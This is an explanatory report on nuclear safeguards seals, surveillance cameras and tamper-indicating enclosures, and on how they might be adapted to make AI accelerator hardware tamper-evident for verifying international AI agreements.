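# Nuclear Safeguards Seals and Surveillance as Models for Tamper-Evident AI Hardware

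## Tamper evidence and why an AI agreement might need it

A tamper-evident device shows lasting signs of interference that a later examination can detect. Nuclear inspectors have used such devices since the 1960s to find out what happened to uranium and plutonium between visits. Researchers now propose fitting them to the computer chips used for advanced AI, so that states that distrust each other could check whether each is keeping to an agreement on how it builds and uses AI.

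In the basic case, an inspector measures the uranium in a steel drum, closes the lid, passes a wire through the lid and the rim, and joins the ends of the wire in a seal. The drum then stays in a building that belongs to the people under inspection. When the inspector returns three months later, the first measurement still holds if the original seal is in place and unopened and the drum has no hole or new weld. Otherwise the inspector has to measure again. *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), training material from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, turns this problem into a class exercise. The students put an object in a box, the teacher takes the box away for the night, and the students have to work out how they would detect any attempt to remove, replace or alter the object.

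The wire and seal on the drum serve only to show the inspector that someone has opened it. They don't keep anyone out, since a pair of cutters will open them in a second. Thicker steel and a heavier lid would make the drum tamper-resistant, so that breaking in would take longer or cost more. A tamper-resistant drum is not necessarily tamper-evident, because a burglar with enough time might get through the thick steel and repair it well enough to leave no trace. A tamper-responsive device detects an intrusion and acts on it at once. That is rarely desirable for a drum of uranium, but it suits electronics, where a chip can erase its secret keys as soon as a drill breaks through its case.

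Locks, seals and tags differ in similar ways. A lock delays or stops entry, but a skilled person may pick it and leave it looking untouched. A seal need not prevent access, provided that it records the access permanently and unambiguously, according to *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, a guide from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). A tag is any feature, natural or applied, that identifies one item, and the simplest is a serial number or bar code. The inspector needs identification as well as a record of opening, because the drum's owner could otherwise replace the seal with another of the same make, or swap the whole drum. The seals that nuclear inspectors use therefore carry individual marks and also serve as tags.

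The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA 2022) defines three more terms from nuclear practice. Containment means the structural features of a building, container or piece of equipment that prevent anyone from reaching or moving the items inside undetected. Surveillance is the collection of information through an inspector's own observation or recording devices, mainly cameras. Both help maintain continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets an inspector rely on an earlier verification. Even a perfect seal on a drum won't reveal that someone removed the contents through a hole in the base, so the IAEA treats the container, the seal and the attachment between them as a single sealing system, and its inspectors have to examine all three.

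### What the IAEA verifies

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation that carries out nuclear inspections, mainly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Article III of the treaty requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks, on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The treaty does not require this of the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China. By the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

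The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153, sets out the standard terms for a comprehensive agreement, which covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. Paragraph 28 gives the objective as the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons or to unknown purposes, and the deterrence of diversion "by the risk of early detection". The objective does not require the Agency to physically stop a diversion. Its inspectors verify and report, and the states that receive the report decide how to respond.

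Most verification is bookkeeping. Inspectors start from the stock of material at the beginning of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the stock they find at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". Paragraph 29 makes this accountancy the measure of fundamental importance and gives containment and surveillance a complementary role. Containment and surveillance cover the months when no inspector is on site, and they save work, since a drum with an intact seal does not need a new measurement every time. Paragraph 75 allows the Agency to install its own surveillance equipment and apply its own seals, but only if the state has agreed and the two sides have written the details into the Subsidiary Arrangements. The state must report without delay if the containment has unexpectedly changed enough that someone could have removed material.

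A broken seal is therefore a reason to look further. Richter's review of these techniques, *Containment and Surveillance*, reads the legal texts as asking seals and cameras to register anomalies, rather than diversions, while inspectors are away. An operator may have cut a wire by accident or in an emergency, and inspectors settle the matter by remeasuring the material. Richter also notes that ranking remeasurement above seals and cameras no longer fits well in some places. Much nuclear material now sits in thick-walled casks that nobody intends to open for periodic stocktaking. Because this material is hard to remeasure, inspectors cannot calculate the probability that they would detect a diversion, and they rely more on seals and cameras. Sealed AI hardware may turn out to be more like these casks than like material that inspectors can easily remeasure.

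### Why proposals for AI start with the chips

An AI accelerator is a processor, such as a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), built for the large volume of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Accelerators are physical objects, whereas software and data are easy to copy and hard to count. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives two reasons for building an agreement around accelerators. Developers of the most advanced models need very large numbers of them, and only a few companies supply them. An agreement might cap the amount of computation used for any one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could let the United States and China pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence that the other side is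 upholding them, but adds that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

Inside one country, a cloud company could monitor how its customers use accelerators and report to the government. Two rival states may have no company or agency that both would trust with such a detailed view of their AI programmes. A state that opened its data centres to a rival's experts might also reveal the techniques that give it a lead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that would do the job of a trusted third party. In this design, called flexHEG, a small "guarantee processor" sits between the accelerator and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions that pass in and out. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips, or a larger group of accelerators that share one guarantee processor.

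The guarantee processor would measure what its accelerator does, for instance by counting operations. It would exchange authenticated messages with the guarantee processors on the other accelerators in the same job to add up the total. It would then use a private key that never leaves the enclosure to sign a statement, such as that a certain model took less than an agreed number of FLOP to train. The other state could check the signature and learn that the model stayed under the limit, without learning the exact figure or anything about how the model works.

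An inspector can rely on the signature only if the enclosure would reveal tampering. The host, the party whose site the other side checks, owns the accelerators and has them to itself for months at a time. If the host could open the enclosure unnoticed, it might feed the guarantee processor false readings while the accelerator did something else, or copy out the private key and sign whatever it liked. Like the inspector with the drum, the inspector here has to know what happened to a box during a long absence, in a building someone else controls.

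Petrie and colleagues call the enclosure in their full design tamper-proof, although they describe tamper response. If the device detected an intrusion, it would wipe its secrets, including the signing key, and it could also blow microscopic fuses that leave the accelerator useless. No such product for AI accelerators appears in the 2025 literature. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which would build the design into a wider system of controls, describes it as conceptual, and the one prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power. They estimate that new accelerators with the hardware built in would displace the old ones at the frontier of AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work. Petrie and colleagues therefore expect that early versions might rely on locks, tamper-evident seals, simple sensors and security cameras. These are nuclear inspectors'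 tools, and they could be ready before the rest of the design. Petrie and colleagues also recommend research on ways to make accelerators already in use tamper-evident.

### When evidence after the fact is enough

An agreement can be designed to detect violations or to prevent them, and Petrie and colleagues allow for both. In a verification-only agreement, the guarantee processor reports what the accelerator has done, and governments decide how to respond. In a rule-enforcing agreement, the processor blocks forbidden work, and a group of states must approve any change to the rules.

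Petrie and Aarne argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is sufficient for verification. It would probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism, so engineers could build it sooner and more simply. Whether it is sufficient depends on the kind of cheat the agreement faces. A covert cheat wants to benefit both from violating the agreement and from appearing to honour it, and loses the second benefit if an inspector finds a drilled enclosure. Tamper evidence deters that cheat without physically preventing tampering, just as it does under INFCIRC/153. But it does so only if inspectors can reach the accelerators, if they discover the tampering before the cheat has benefited from the violation, and if discovery has consequences. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, assume the last of these conditions when they write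 that other states could deter detectable attacks through retaliation.

Petrie and colleagues report a simple game-theoretic model that helps estimate how quickly cheating must be detected. In it, states keep to an agreement under three conditions. Cheating must be detected early enough that the cheater has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race for dominance. The states must also put the risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10 per cent or more, and they must not value victory at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, cheating at those limits is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as the value of 1 for keeping the agreement. If earlier detection cut the chance of winning to 60 per cent, the value of cheating would fall to 0.81. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows why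 the interval between inspections matters as much as the quality of the seal.

The IAEA has long faced the same timing problem. It estimates how long a state would need to complete each possible route to nuclear material for a weapon, and sorts the routes into those that would take up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more. It inspects more often where the route is short or the material is sensitive. An AI agreement would need similar estimates for a forbidden training run, and would have to revise them whenever chips or methods improved.

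Tamper evidence cannot prevent some violations, however good the seal is. A government may decide to abandon the agreement, turn the inspectors away, cut every seal in full view of the cameras and use the accelerators for a forbidden project. The cut seals would reveal the violation but not stop it. Petrie and Aarne conclude that promises about future use need tamper response, which disables the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the guarantee processor. The same applies to anyone who does not fear punishment, such as a terrorist group that has seized some hardware or a state strong enough to withstand retaliation. Petrie and colleagues concede that even tamper response would not constrain a determined chip-making state forever, because such a state could start producing accelerators without the mechanism.

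The usefulness of tamper evidence also depends on how many devices a violator must alter. Training a large model in secret would mean altering a great many accelerators, so an inspector who examines a modest sample has a fair chance of finding one of them. But Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model from the protected hardware may require compromising only one device. An inspector might never examine that device, or might find the damage a month later, when the copy is already out and can't be recalled. Evidence after the fact therefore comes too late for an agreement meant to keep models from spreading.

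A seal also preserves only what an inspector knew when fitting it. If a factory has built a flaw into the guarantee processor, an intact enclosure keeps the flaw in place, and accelerators that a state never declared carry no seal. In the 1990s the IAEA had to strengthen its system after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in states with comprehensive agreements. Aarne and Petrie would address the equivalent danger in AI by overseeing chip factories and keeping a register of powerful accelerators, and any sealing scheme would depend on these measures.

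Within those limits, Petrie and Aarne are optimistic about borrowing from nuclear inspectors. They think tamper-evident seals and round-the-clock cameras could be fairly simple to adapt, since data centres typically have the cameras already. They acknowledge that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but think it would probably be difficult to do this to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. They are assuming a good deal about how seals work and how inspectors check them, and it is unclear which properties of nuclear seals would carry over to AI hardware. An accelerator gives off heat and needs repairs, so it is harder to keep sealed for years than a drum of uranium. If an inspector finds a broken seal on the drum, the uranium can still be measured, but an accelerator behind a broken seal may hold no trace of what it computed the month before.

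## How a seal shows identity and integrity

An inspector who returns to a sealed drum must check that the seal is the one they attached (identity) and that nobody has opened it since (integrity). An inspector who checks only for damage will accept an undamaged substitute of the same make. If the drum's owner instead works the wire out of the original seal and puts it back, an inspector who checks only the seal's marks will accept it, because the marks are still correct.

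One IAEA seal uses separate physical parts to show identity and integrity. The agency's handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes a sealing bolt that replaces an ordinary bolt in the lid of an underwater container of spent reactor fuel. Inside, a random arrangement of metal discs establishes the bolt's identity, and a brittle part that snaps when anyone tries to remove the bolt establishes its integrity. An inspector sends ultrasonic pulses through the bolt and compares the echoes with those recorded at installation. The discs can still be read after the brittle part snaps, so the inspector can tell a broken original from a substitute. This matters because a crane driver might break a bolt by accident, whereas a counterfeit is evidence of deliberate tampering.

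The arrangement of discs serves as a unique signature because it is so irregular that nobody, including the manufacturer, could readily reproduce it. A serial number would also identify the bolt, but someone could stamp the same number on another one. The inspector records the signature before leaving the seal with the host. Later comparisons depend on the accuracy of that record, so the host must not be able to alter it.

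Engineers divide seals into passive and active. A passive seal needs no power while it is attached, although the inspector's reader may send light or sound through it. An active seal needs continuous power because it monitors its own closure. *Material Sealing and Monitoring*, a set of Sandia slides (Hymel, 2014), compares the two. Passive seals are usually cheap to apply and read, but the inspector has to stand beside them, sometimes in a radiation field, and learns of an opening only at the next visit. Active seals can report an opening promptly and complicate an attack, but they cost more and may need regular maintenance.

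### Passive seals

The metal cap seal, or E-CAP, is a coin-sized copper and brass device. The IAEA adapted it from a US Internal Revenue Service seal and began using it in 1966, according to Sandia National Laboratories. Before a seal goes into the field, IAEA staff mark its inside surface with solder and scratches and photograph the marks. At the site, an inspector runs a multistrand wire around the item, secures the ends inside the seal and snaps a double copper cap onto the base. *Small device, big effect* (Wagman, 2022), an article in the IAEA's magazine, describes how an inspector later returns to examine the wire and the enclosure, cuts the wire, and takes it and the seal to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. Staff there open the seal and compare the marks with the photograph.

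The marks are inside the seal, so the host would have to break open the genuine one to learn what a counterfeit must copy. The inspector can't see the marks without opening the seal either, so every check uses up a seal, and the result has to wait until it reaches Vienna. Where an agreement depends on early detection, the journey adds to the delay already caused by the interval between inspections.

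Deciding whether somebody has opened an E-CAP also takes a good deal of personal judgement. Heidi Smartt, who works on seals at Sandia, told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that examiners handle each returned seal and look for anything worrying in its appearance. The materials cost perhaps a dollar, but the examination work occupies about two staff members. The IAEA uses about 18,000 seals a year, according to the magazine. If each examiner works 220 days a year, that comes to roughly 40 seals per examiner per day.

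The wire is another weakness. It is ordinary metal with no unique signature, so someone might cut it and splice the ends together without touching the seal. The IAEA was developing an eddy-current probe to detect this and expected to have it in the field in 2012. Such a probe induces small currents in the metal, and a break or a join disturbs them. The IAEA also planned to scan the surface of each cap with a laser, so that a machine could identify the cap by the metal's natural texture, with fewer errors than people make when comparing photographs.

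The COBRA seal makes its wire part of the signature. The wire is a loop of plastic optical fibres, with both ends of the bundle inside the seal body. As the inspector closes the seal, a blade cuts into the bundle and blocks the light in some strands at random. The inspector then shines a light into the ends of the loop, and a camera records the magnified pattern of bright and dark strands. A later inspector takes the same picture and compares the two on the spot, without removing the seal. Since the light has to travel round the loop, anyone who cut the bundle elsewhere would have to rejoin it so that the same strands lit up in the same places. In the fifth version, COBRA V, the manufacturer also moulds reflective metal particles into the plastic body. These appear in the same image as the fibres, so moving the fibres into a new body would change the picture.

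COBRA seals cost about a hundred dollars each, according to Cody Corbin of Sandia. They take longer to install than a metal cap, which matters when the inspector is working in a radiation field, and radiation also affects the fibres. The host can see the pattern as well as the inspector can, so a COBRA signature has to be hard to reproduce even from a good photograph. An E-CAP signature gains some protection from being hidden.

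In 2020 the IAEA asked companies and individuals for a better passive loop seal. It wanted inspectors to be able to authenticate a seal in the field without breaking it, and it was interested in materials that would make tampering more obvious. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes the task from inside the Agency as a balance between cost, security and usability. It also notes that the old seal had become part of safeguards culture after 50 years, which made it harder to replace.

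The Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS) came from an internal IAEA project. It consists of aluminium and polycarbonate parts with unique patterns etched into their surfaces, and an inspector can attach it without tools. A handheld reader with a special lens and light takes three reference photographs, which the inspector sends to Vienna with details of the seal's location. On the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the new photographs with the reference ones. The reader also logs who attached and checked the seal, when and where. Staff used to manage these records by hand.

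Like COBRA, the FVPS has a visible signature instead of a secret one, so it can be checked quickly. It is less clear from outside the Agency how the seal shows that somebody has opened it, because the IAEA mentions "other tamper-indicating design features" besides the patterns but doesn't describe them. Withholding the details may be prudent, but a state that had to rely on another party's seal would want to know more. The FVPS also has no electronics, so it cannot report an opening between visits.

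Smartt and Corbin have worked on another way to make the examiner's judgement less subjective. Their prototype is a puck-shaped seal containing water beads soaked in L-DOPA, a chemical that turns brown when it meets oxygen. The random swirl of coloured beads gives the seal its identity. If anyone damages the seal or pulls out the wire loop, air gets in and a brown stain spreads from the spot. The stain can appear within an hour, is obvious within a day, and cannot be reversed. The final assembly has to take place without oxygen, which could raise the price. Sandia's researchers stress that the IAEA is not a customer.

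### An electronic seal that records openings

The seals described so far suit a drum that nobody should open. At many sites, however, staff have legitimate reasons to open a container or room, and inspectors need to know when they did. The Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) records the date, time and duration of every opening, and inspectors can compare this log with the operator's account. The operator may attach the seal if IAEA inspectors verify it before anyone detaches it. This kind of seal would suit AI accelerators better than an E-CAP, since technicians have to reach the accelerators for repairs.

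The EOSS sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fibre about every 125 milliseconds and records an opening if the pulse fails to return. To cut the loop unnoticed, an intruder would have to cut and rejoin a fibre 9 micrometres in diameter between one pulse and the next, and in 2011 the IAEA knew of no way to do this. The loop can be more than a kilometre long, enough to go around many containers. Inspectors can chain up to 32 nearby seals and read them all through one connection.

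An EOSS is identified by secret cryptographic keys in its memory, rather than by scratches or a fibre pattern, and it uses these keys to show that its data are genuine. Someone who copied the keys could build a false seal that reported an unbroken loop while the inspector was away, so the housing has to protect them. Microswitches detect an attempt to open the housing, and a foil of fine wires lines the whole interior so that a drill would break a wire. In either case the seal deletes its keys and becomes unusable. An emergency battery lasts for about ten years and keeps enough power in reserve to erase the keys. The flexHEG design would use much the same tamper response to protect the signing keys of its guarantee processors.

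The main batteries need replacement far more often. The IAEA estimates that they last two years and Sandia National Laboratories estimates three, although a seal in a long-term installation can use external power. Electronic seals can cost a few thousand dollars each. At $2,000 each, replacing the 17,000 passive seals that the IAEA verified in 2021 would cost $34 million. The IAEA can reuse electronic seals, which reduces the cost difference over time, but the initial cost helps explain why it has kept simple passive seals for most purposes.

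Electronics also go out of date. The IAEA's first electronic seal, VACOSS, dates from the late 1970s and could record only ten time-stamped events from its fibre loop, so at a busy storage site its memory might fill up before the next inspection. In 1998 the IAEA asked for capacity for a thousand events. The manufacturer later stopped supporting VACOSS, and the EOSS replaced it. The IAEA has now begun to replace the EOSS as well, while the metal cap seal has remained in use for nearly 60 years.

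### From shared secrets to public keys

The EOSS authenticates its data using 3-DES, a symmetric cipher, with 128-bit keys. The seal and the inspector's equipment therefore hold the same secret key. The seal uses the key to compute a code from each message, and the inspector's equipment repeats the computation. If the codes match, the message came from somebody who had the key, and nobody has altered it since. But anyone who can check a message this way can also forge one.

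*Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues, 2014) explains how Sandia tackled the problem in its own item monitors, which are active seals with a fibre loop that send their data to the inspectorate over a network. The paper assumes that the site operator is an adversary who controls the network. In the earliest version, staff loaded two symmetric keys into each monitor by hand, one for authentication and one for encryption, and loaded the same keys into the inspectorate's computer. A fleet of 2,000 monitors would need 4,000 secret keys. Each key would exist outside its monitor for at least a while, and a thief who obtained both keys for one monitor could forge its messages.

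Sandia started with symmetric cryptography because it needs much less computation, which matters when a battery has to last for several years, and because it allows simpler electronics. An inspectorate that distrusts the manufacturer can take a sample monitor apart, and hidden features are easier to find when the parts are simple.

Faster processors made public-key, or asymmetric, cryptography practical for later versions. The monitor generates a pair of keys inside its housing, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the inspectorate. To sign a message, the monitor computes a hash, a short digest that changes if the message changes, and encrypts it with the private key. It sends this signature with the message. The inspectorate computes the hash of the message it received, decrypts the signature with the public key and compares the two hashes. If the keys are long enough, even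 the most powerful computers would need decades to work out the private key from the public one. Someone who steals the public key can therefore check signatures but cannot produce them. If the monitor detects an intrusion, it destroys the private key.

Public keys raise the identity problem again, because the inspectorate has to know that a key belongs to its own monitor. In Sandia's second version, the monitor sent its public key over the operator's network when it first connected. The operator could intercept this key and substitute one of its own. It could then alter the monitor's reports and re-sign them with its own private key, and the inspectorate would find every signature valid. Encryption with a key loaded in advance made this attack much harder, but only while that key stayed secret.

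Sandia's remedy was a separate device called a Signing Authority, which the inspectorate controls. Before a monitor leaves a secure place such as the inspectorate's headquarters, the Signing Authority signs the monitor's public key. The monitor later sends the key and this signature over the operator's network. The inspectorate already has a trusted copy of the Signing Authority's public key, so it can tell if anyone has replaced the monitor's key. Signing the key, like photographing the scratches inside a metal cap, lets the inspectorate record the seal's identity before the host can interfere.

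Coram and colleagues kept symmetric encryption for message contents to save power. In their fourth version, the monitor and the inspectorate each contribute half of a fresh encryption key, so nobody has to load one by hand. The two exchange these halves under temporary key pairs, which they then discard, so an attacker who recorded all the traffic and later extracted the monitor's permanent private key still could not read the old messages.

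The IAEA's newest electronic seal is the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS). Its name suggests that it uses public-key cryptography, and the Agency had already stated a preference for private and public keys in its 1998 requirements. The IAEA report that covers the seal's introduction gives no details of its design, so the AUAS may not work like Sandia's monitors, which show what switching to public-key cryptography can achieve. The switch would be especially useful if two states had to read the same device, because each could hold the public key without being able to forge the other's evidence.

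### Numbers and replacement

The IAEA's published figures measure different things, so it is hard to read a trend from them. Around 2006 the agency put about 30,000 passive and 2,000 active seals into the field each year, along with a few hundred for special applications. Sandia's 2013 slides give annual use of about 18,000 metal caps, 12,000 adhesive seals (strips of tape for jobs of a day or less) and 1,200 COBRA seals. The IAEA Bulletin's 2016 figure of more than 23,000 is the number of seals in place at nuclear facilities, not the number used each year. In 2020 the agency was distributing and verifying over 15,000 metal caps a year.

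Wagman reports that over 17,000 passive seals were verified in 2021, while the IAEA elsewhere gives a total of 27,900 for seals of every kind. Electronic seals, which inspectors can read more than once, may account for much of the difference. On either count, the Agency makes more than 17,000 checks a year, so saving a few minutes on each one adds up.

The IAEA produced the first FVPS units for pilot use in 2022 and planned to expand their use from 2023 and eventually replace every metal cap. In August 2025 it reported that the FVPS was still gradually replacing the metal cap. The AUAS is at an earlier stage. The IAEA's procurement notice *Testing and assembly of Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS)* (2024) invited quotations in October of that year. By mid-2025 the seal had reached eight facilities in four states, and engineers had finished designing a wireless version. E-CAP and EOSS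 seals therefore remain in service beside their successors. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), published in January, still asks member states to help develop more secure and efficient containment technologies, but does not include this among its 17 top priorities.

The IAEA reports that its electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems exceeded 99.9 per cent availability in the year to June 2025, calculated from system failures as a share of uses. This is good evidence that electronics can work reliably at a host's site for long periods, but it does not measure how hard the seals are to defeat.

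### When someone can bypass the seal

Suppose a seal has a signature that nobody can copy and a body that nobody can open undetected. An inspector loops it through a hasp on the door of a steel cabinet. While the inspector is away, the owner drives the pins out of the hinges, opens the door from the hinge side, removes the contents and puts the pins back. The inspector returns and correctly finds that the seal is the original and has not been opened, even though the cabinet is now empty.

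A seal fails if the owner can get into the cabinet without disturbing it. Sandia National Laboratories defines a seal as a device that anyone seeking access must remove, tamper with or destroy, leaving a record. A unique signature helps with the record, but whether the owner must go through the seal depends on the cabinet and on how the inspector has attached the loop. The owner might unbolt the hasp, or cut the wire of an E-CAP and splice it. COBRA and the EOSS make splicing much harder because they monitor the loop itself, but a pulse sent through a fibre eight times a second cannot detect that the hasp has been removed with the fibre still in it.

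A better signature may add little security if the container can be opened without disturbing the seal. Suppose, using invented figures, that inspectors would detect a counterfeit seal 99 per cent of the time, a reopened one 90 per cent of the time and a disturbed hinge 10 per cent of the time. An owner who knows these odds will choose the hinge, so inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of detecting the theft. Raising the detection rate for counterfeits to 99.99 per cent would not change that chance. Welding the hinge pins, or running the loop so that the door cannot move on either side, would help far more. The same reasoning explains why the IAEA has its inspectors examine the container and the attachment as well as the seal.

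The bypass problem applies to all five of the main designs, so the limits in the table below are additional to it.

| Seal | Source of identity | Evidence of integrity | How inspectors read it | Power | Main limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-CAP | Scratches and solder inside the cap | Condition of the cap and wire | Remove it, then open it in Vienna and compare photographs | None | Slow and partly subjective; wire has no signature | In use since 1966; FVPS gradually replacing it in 2025 |
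| COBRA | Random pattern of bright and dark fibres; reflective particles in COBRA V | The same pattern, since the light travels round the loop | Camera on site | None while attached | Dearer and slower to install than E-CAP; sensitive to radiation; no report between visits | About 1,200 a year in 2013 |
| FVPS | Patterns etched into its surfaces | Comparison with reference photographs; other features undisclosed | Handheld reader on site | None while attached | No report between visits | Pilot use in 2022; expansion planned from 2023 |
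| EOSS | Secret keys in protected memory | Light pulses through a fibre loop, with a log of openings | Electronic reader on site, or remotely | Batteries for two to three years, or external supply | High price; maintenance; anyone with the shared key can forge data | AUAS began to replace it by 2025 |
| AUAS | Probably a private key, judging by its name | Design details not given in the IAEA's 2025 report | Electronically; wireless version designed by 2024 | Required | Little public information | Eight facilities in four states by mid-2025 |

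## Enclosures and cameras that cover what a seal cannot

Even with the steel cabinet's hinges welded, its owner could cut through the back, a side, the top or the floor, take out the contents, weld a patch over the hole and repaint it. The seal on the door would remain intact. Inspectors can detect this with a tamper-indicating enclosure, whose walls show evidence of penetration, or with a camera that records anyone who approaches.

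According to Richter, inspectors in 2008 still mostly checked containers by eye. Smartt and Gastelum's 2015 survey, *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey*, still found more research on seals than on enclosures, even though new technology was making both easier to attack.

How well a container can reveal tampering depends largely on who owns it. The IAEA specifies and owns the cabinets that house its instruments, so it can choose coatings, finishes and welds that are hard to repair invisibly. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) describes one such system, a monitor that measures the enrichment of uranium gas flowing through a plant's pipes. Its parts sit in sealed boxes joined by special tubing, under a paint that makes tampering noticeable. The IAEA first used it at Natanz in Iran in January 2016. But nuclear plants generally specify the drums and casks that hold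 their own material. They use many designs and may not let inspectors coat or modify them. Accelerators already in data centres would pose the same difficulty, because they belong to the host.

### Three ways to classify an enclosure

Smartt and Gastelum classify enclosures by scale, by function and by how inspectors verify them. The smallest enclosure is the body of a seal or camera. A larger one surrounds the item under inspection, such as a cabinet or a storage container, and the largest is a whole room.

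A shell integrity indicator is a wall that retains visible damage, such as a scratch or a broken pattern. An event recorder records that something has penetrated the wall, and usually when. An internal environment monitor measures a condition inside, such as light, pressure, vapour or radio-wave behaviour, and assumes that a breach will change it. A pressure sensor therefore works only if a hole would alter the pressure. An intruder may also be able to restore the original condition, for instance by closing the hole to make the box dark again, so the monitor has to keep a record that nobody can erase. The same applies to a room fitted with infrared or microwave sensors, since the room returns to normal when the intruder leaves.

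Inspectors verify some enclosures by looking at or photographing them. They verify others by reading signals from sensors in the wall, or by scanning the wall and comparing the result with an earlier scan. These categories overlap, and specialists disagree about how best to define them. An optical fibre in the wall of a camera housing, for example, is both a shell integrity indicator and an event recorder.

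### Walls that keep a record of damage

Anodised aluminium is common on IAEA equipment. An electrical or chemical process forms a layer of aluminium oxide, which has a different texture and crystal structure from the metal underneath. A cut breaks this layer and exposes the bare metal. An intruder who filled the cut would also have to recreate the oxide to match the surface around it.

For small devices, a manufacturer can mix particles into the casing in an arrangement that can't be reproduced. The body of a COBRA V seal, for example, contains reflective hematite particles. Drilling changes their positions and orientations, and a reader can detect the change by comparing images. Smartt and Gastelum think this would not be feasible for a wall or even a large cabinet panel.

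A ceramic or glass body shatters when someone tries to drill it, and the intruder then has to put the fragments back together without visible joins. Sandia and Savannah River National Laboratory used this principle in their Ceramic Seal. They also added conductive layers inside the cap and a coating that glows under ultraviolet light, so an intruder who repaired the ceramic would still have to repair the layers and the coating.

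Conductive layers and optical fibres can reveal a hole as it is being made. A drill that cuts a fibre stops the light passing through it, and one that breaks a conductive layer changes the layer's electrical resistance. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used this idea for large objects in its Whole Container Seal, a conductive fabric with nodes that measure resistance. These systems need electricity, which may rule them out under water, during long gaps between inspections or where a plant's rules forbid them. An inspector can instead shine a light through an unpowered fibre at each visit, as with a COBRA seal.

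An attacker can also target the electronics in an active enclosure. Some memory cells keep their contents without power at very low temperatures, so in theory someone could freeze an EOSS seal, short-circuit its battery and read the keys before they disappeared. Richter explains that the seal therefore monitors its own temperature and erases the keys when it gets too cold.

If the plant owns the container and won't allow changes to it, inspectors can scan its wall as it is. An eddy-current scanner, which works like the IAEA's probe for seal wires, measures how the metal's conductivity and magnetic permeability vary from place to place. These variations identify the container, and drilling, plugging or re-welding alters them. Flash thermography heats a surface briefly and records its temperature from a distance, so it can also cover the walls of a room. Both methods need an earlier reference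 scan and access to every side, which may not be possible for the underside of a heavy cask.

### A material that bruises

All these methods except the powered ones require someone to judge whether a mark is suspicious. In a nuclear plant, equipment picks up scratches and dents from ordinary handling. An inspector who finds dozens of harmless marks at every visit may overlook one left by tampering, or spend hours investigating them all.

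Sandia's researchers developed the brown-staining material in their puck-shaped seal to make this decision easier. *Visually Obvious Tamper-Indicating Enclosure based on O2-Sensitivity* (Smartt, Corbin and Livesay, 2020) explains how it works in an enclosure. Droplets of L-DOPA solution sit in silicone, which lets oxygen through easily, and epoxy around the silicone keeps air out. When the researchers drilled through the epoxy, oxygen spread through the silicone and turned the droplets from faint yellow to dark brown over about a day. A single hole can eventually discolour the whole enclosure, so an inspector can tell that it has been pierced without finding the hole.

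The enclosure also has to stay pale when nobody has tampered with it. Heat may speed up the movement of oxygen through intact epoxy, which might turn the box brown. Smartt and colleagues planned tests in a humidity chamber to check for such false alarms. They also changed the liquid to widen its temperature range. A mixture of 60 parts propylene glycol to 40 parts water, for example, freezes at −48 °C and boils at 107 °C.

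By early 2024 the team was testing dozens of pucks at temperatures from about −30 to 66 °C and using intense ultraviolet light to simulate up to three years of ageing (Sandia Lab News, *Bruised and bleeding*, 2024). It had also made complete enclosures from the material. These enclosures won an R&D 100 award, an American prize for new technology (Rock-Torcivia, *R&D 100 Winners protecting nuclear materials*, 2025). The award is weak evidence that the material would resist a skilled attacker, and some spent fuel will stay in storage for decades, far longer than the three years simulated.

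The team also worked on a version in tiny capsules. Sandia National Laboratories' *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures with Visually Obvious Tamper Response (Final Project Report)* (2021) lists walls, plant-owned containers and circuit boards among the things inspectors might spray or paint with it. The coating would help with containers that inspectors cannot replace, if the owner agreed to it.

Like a seal, an enclosure needs a unique identity, or the host could replace a bruised one with a fresh copy. Coloured beads can provide that identity, as they do in the puck-shaped seal.

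| Method | Power while in place | Effect of ordinary wear | Use on large surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anodised aluminium | None | Scratches may resemble tampering | Suits equipment housings; larger areas take longer to inspect |
| Hematite particles | None | Scratches may obscure the pattern | Not feasible for large panels |
| Ceramic or glass | None | May break in normal handling | Mainly seal bodies so far |
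| Optical fibre | Needed for continuous monitoring | Depends how deep in the wall it lies | Can wrap a container |
| Conductive layer or fabric | Needed | Depends how deep in the wall it lies | Fabric can surround a large container |
| Eddy-current scanning | Only in the inspector's instrument | New dents may alter the reading | Works on conductive walls that inspectors can reach |
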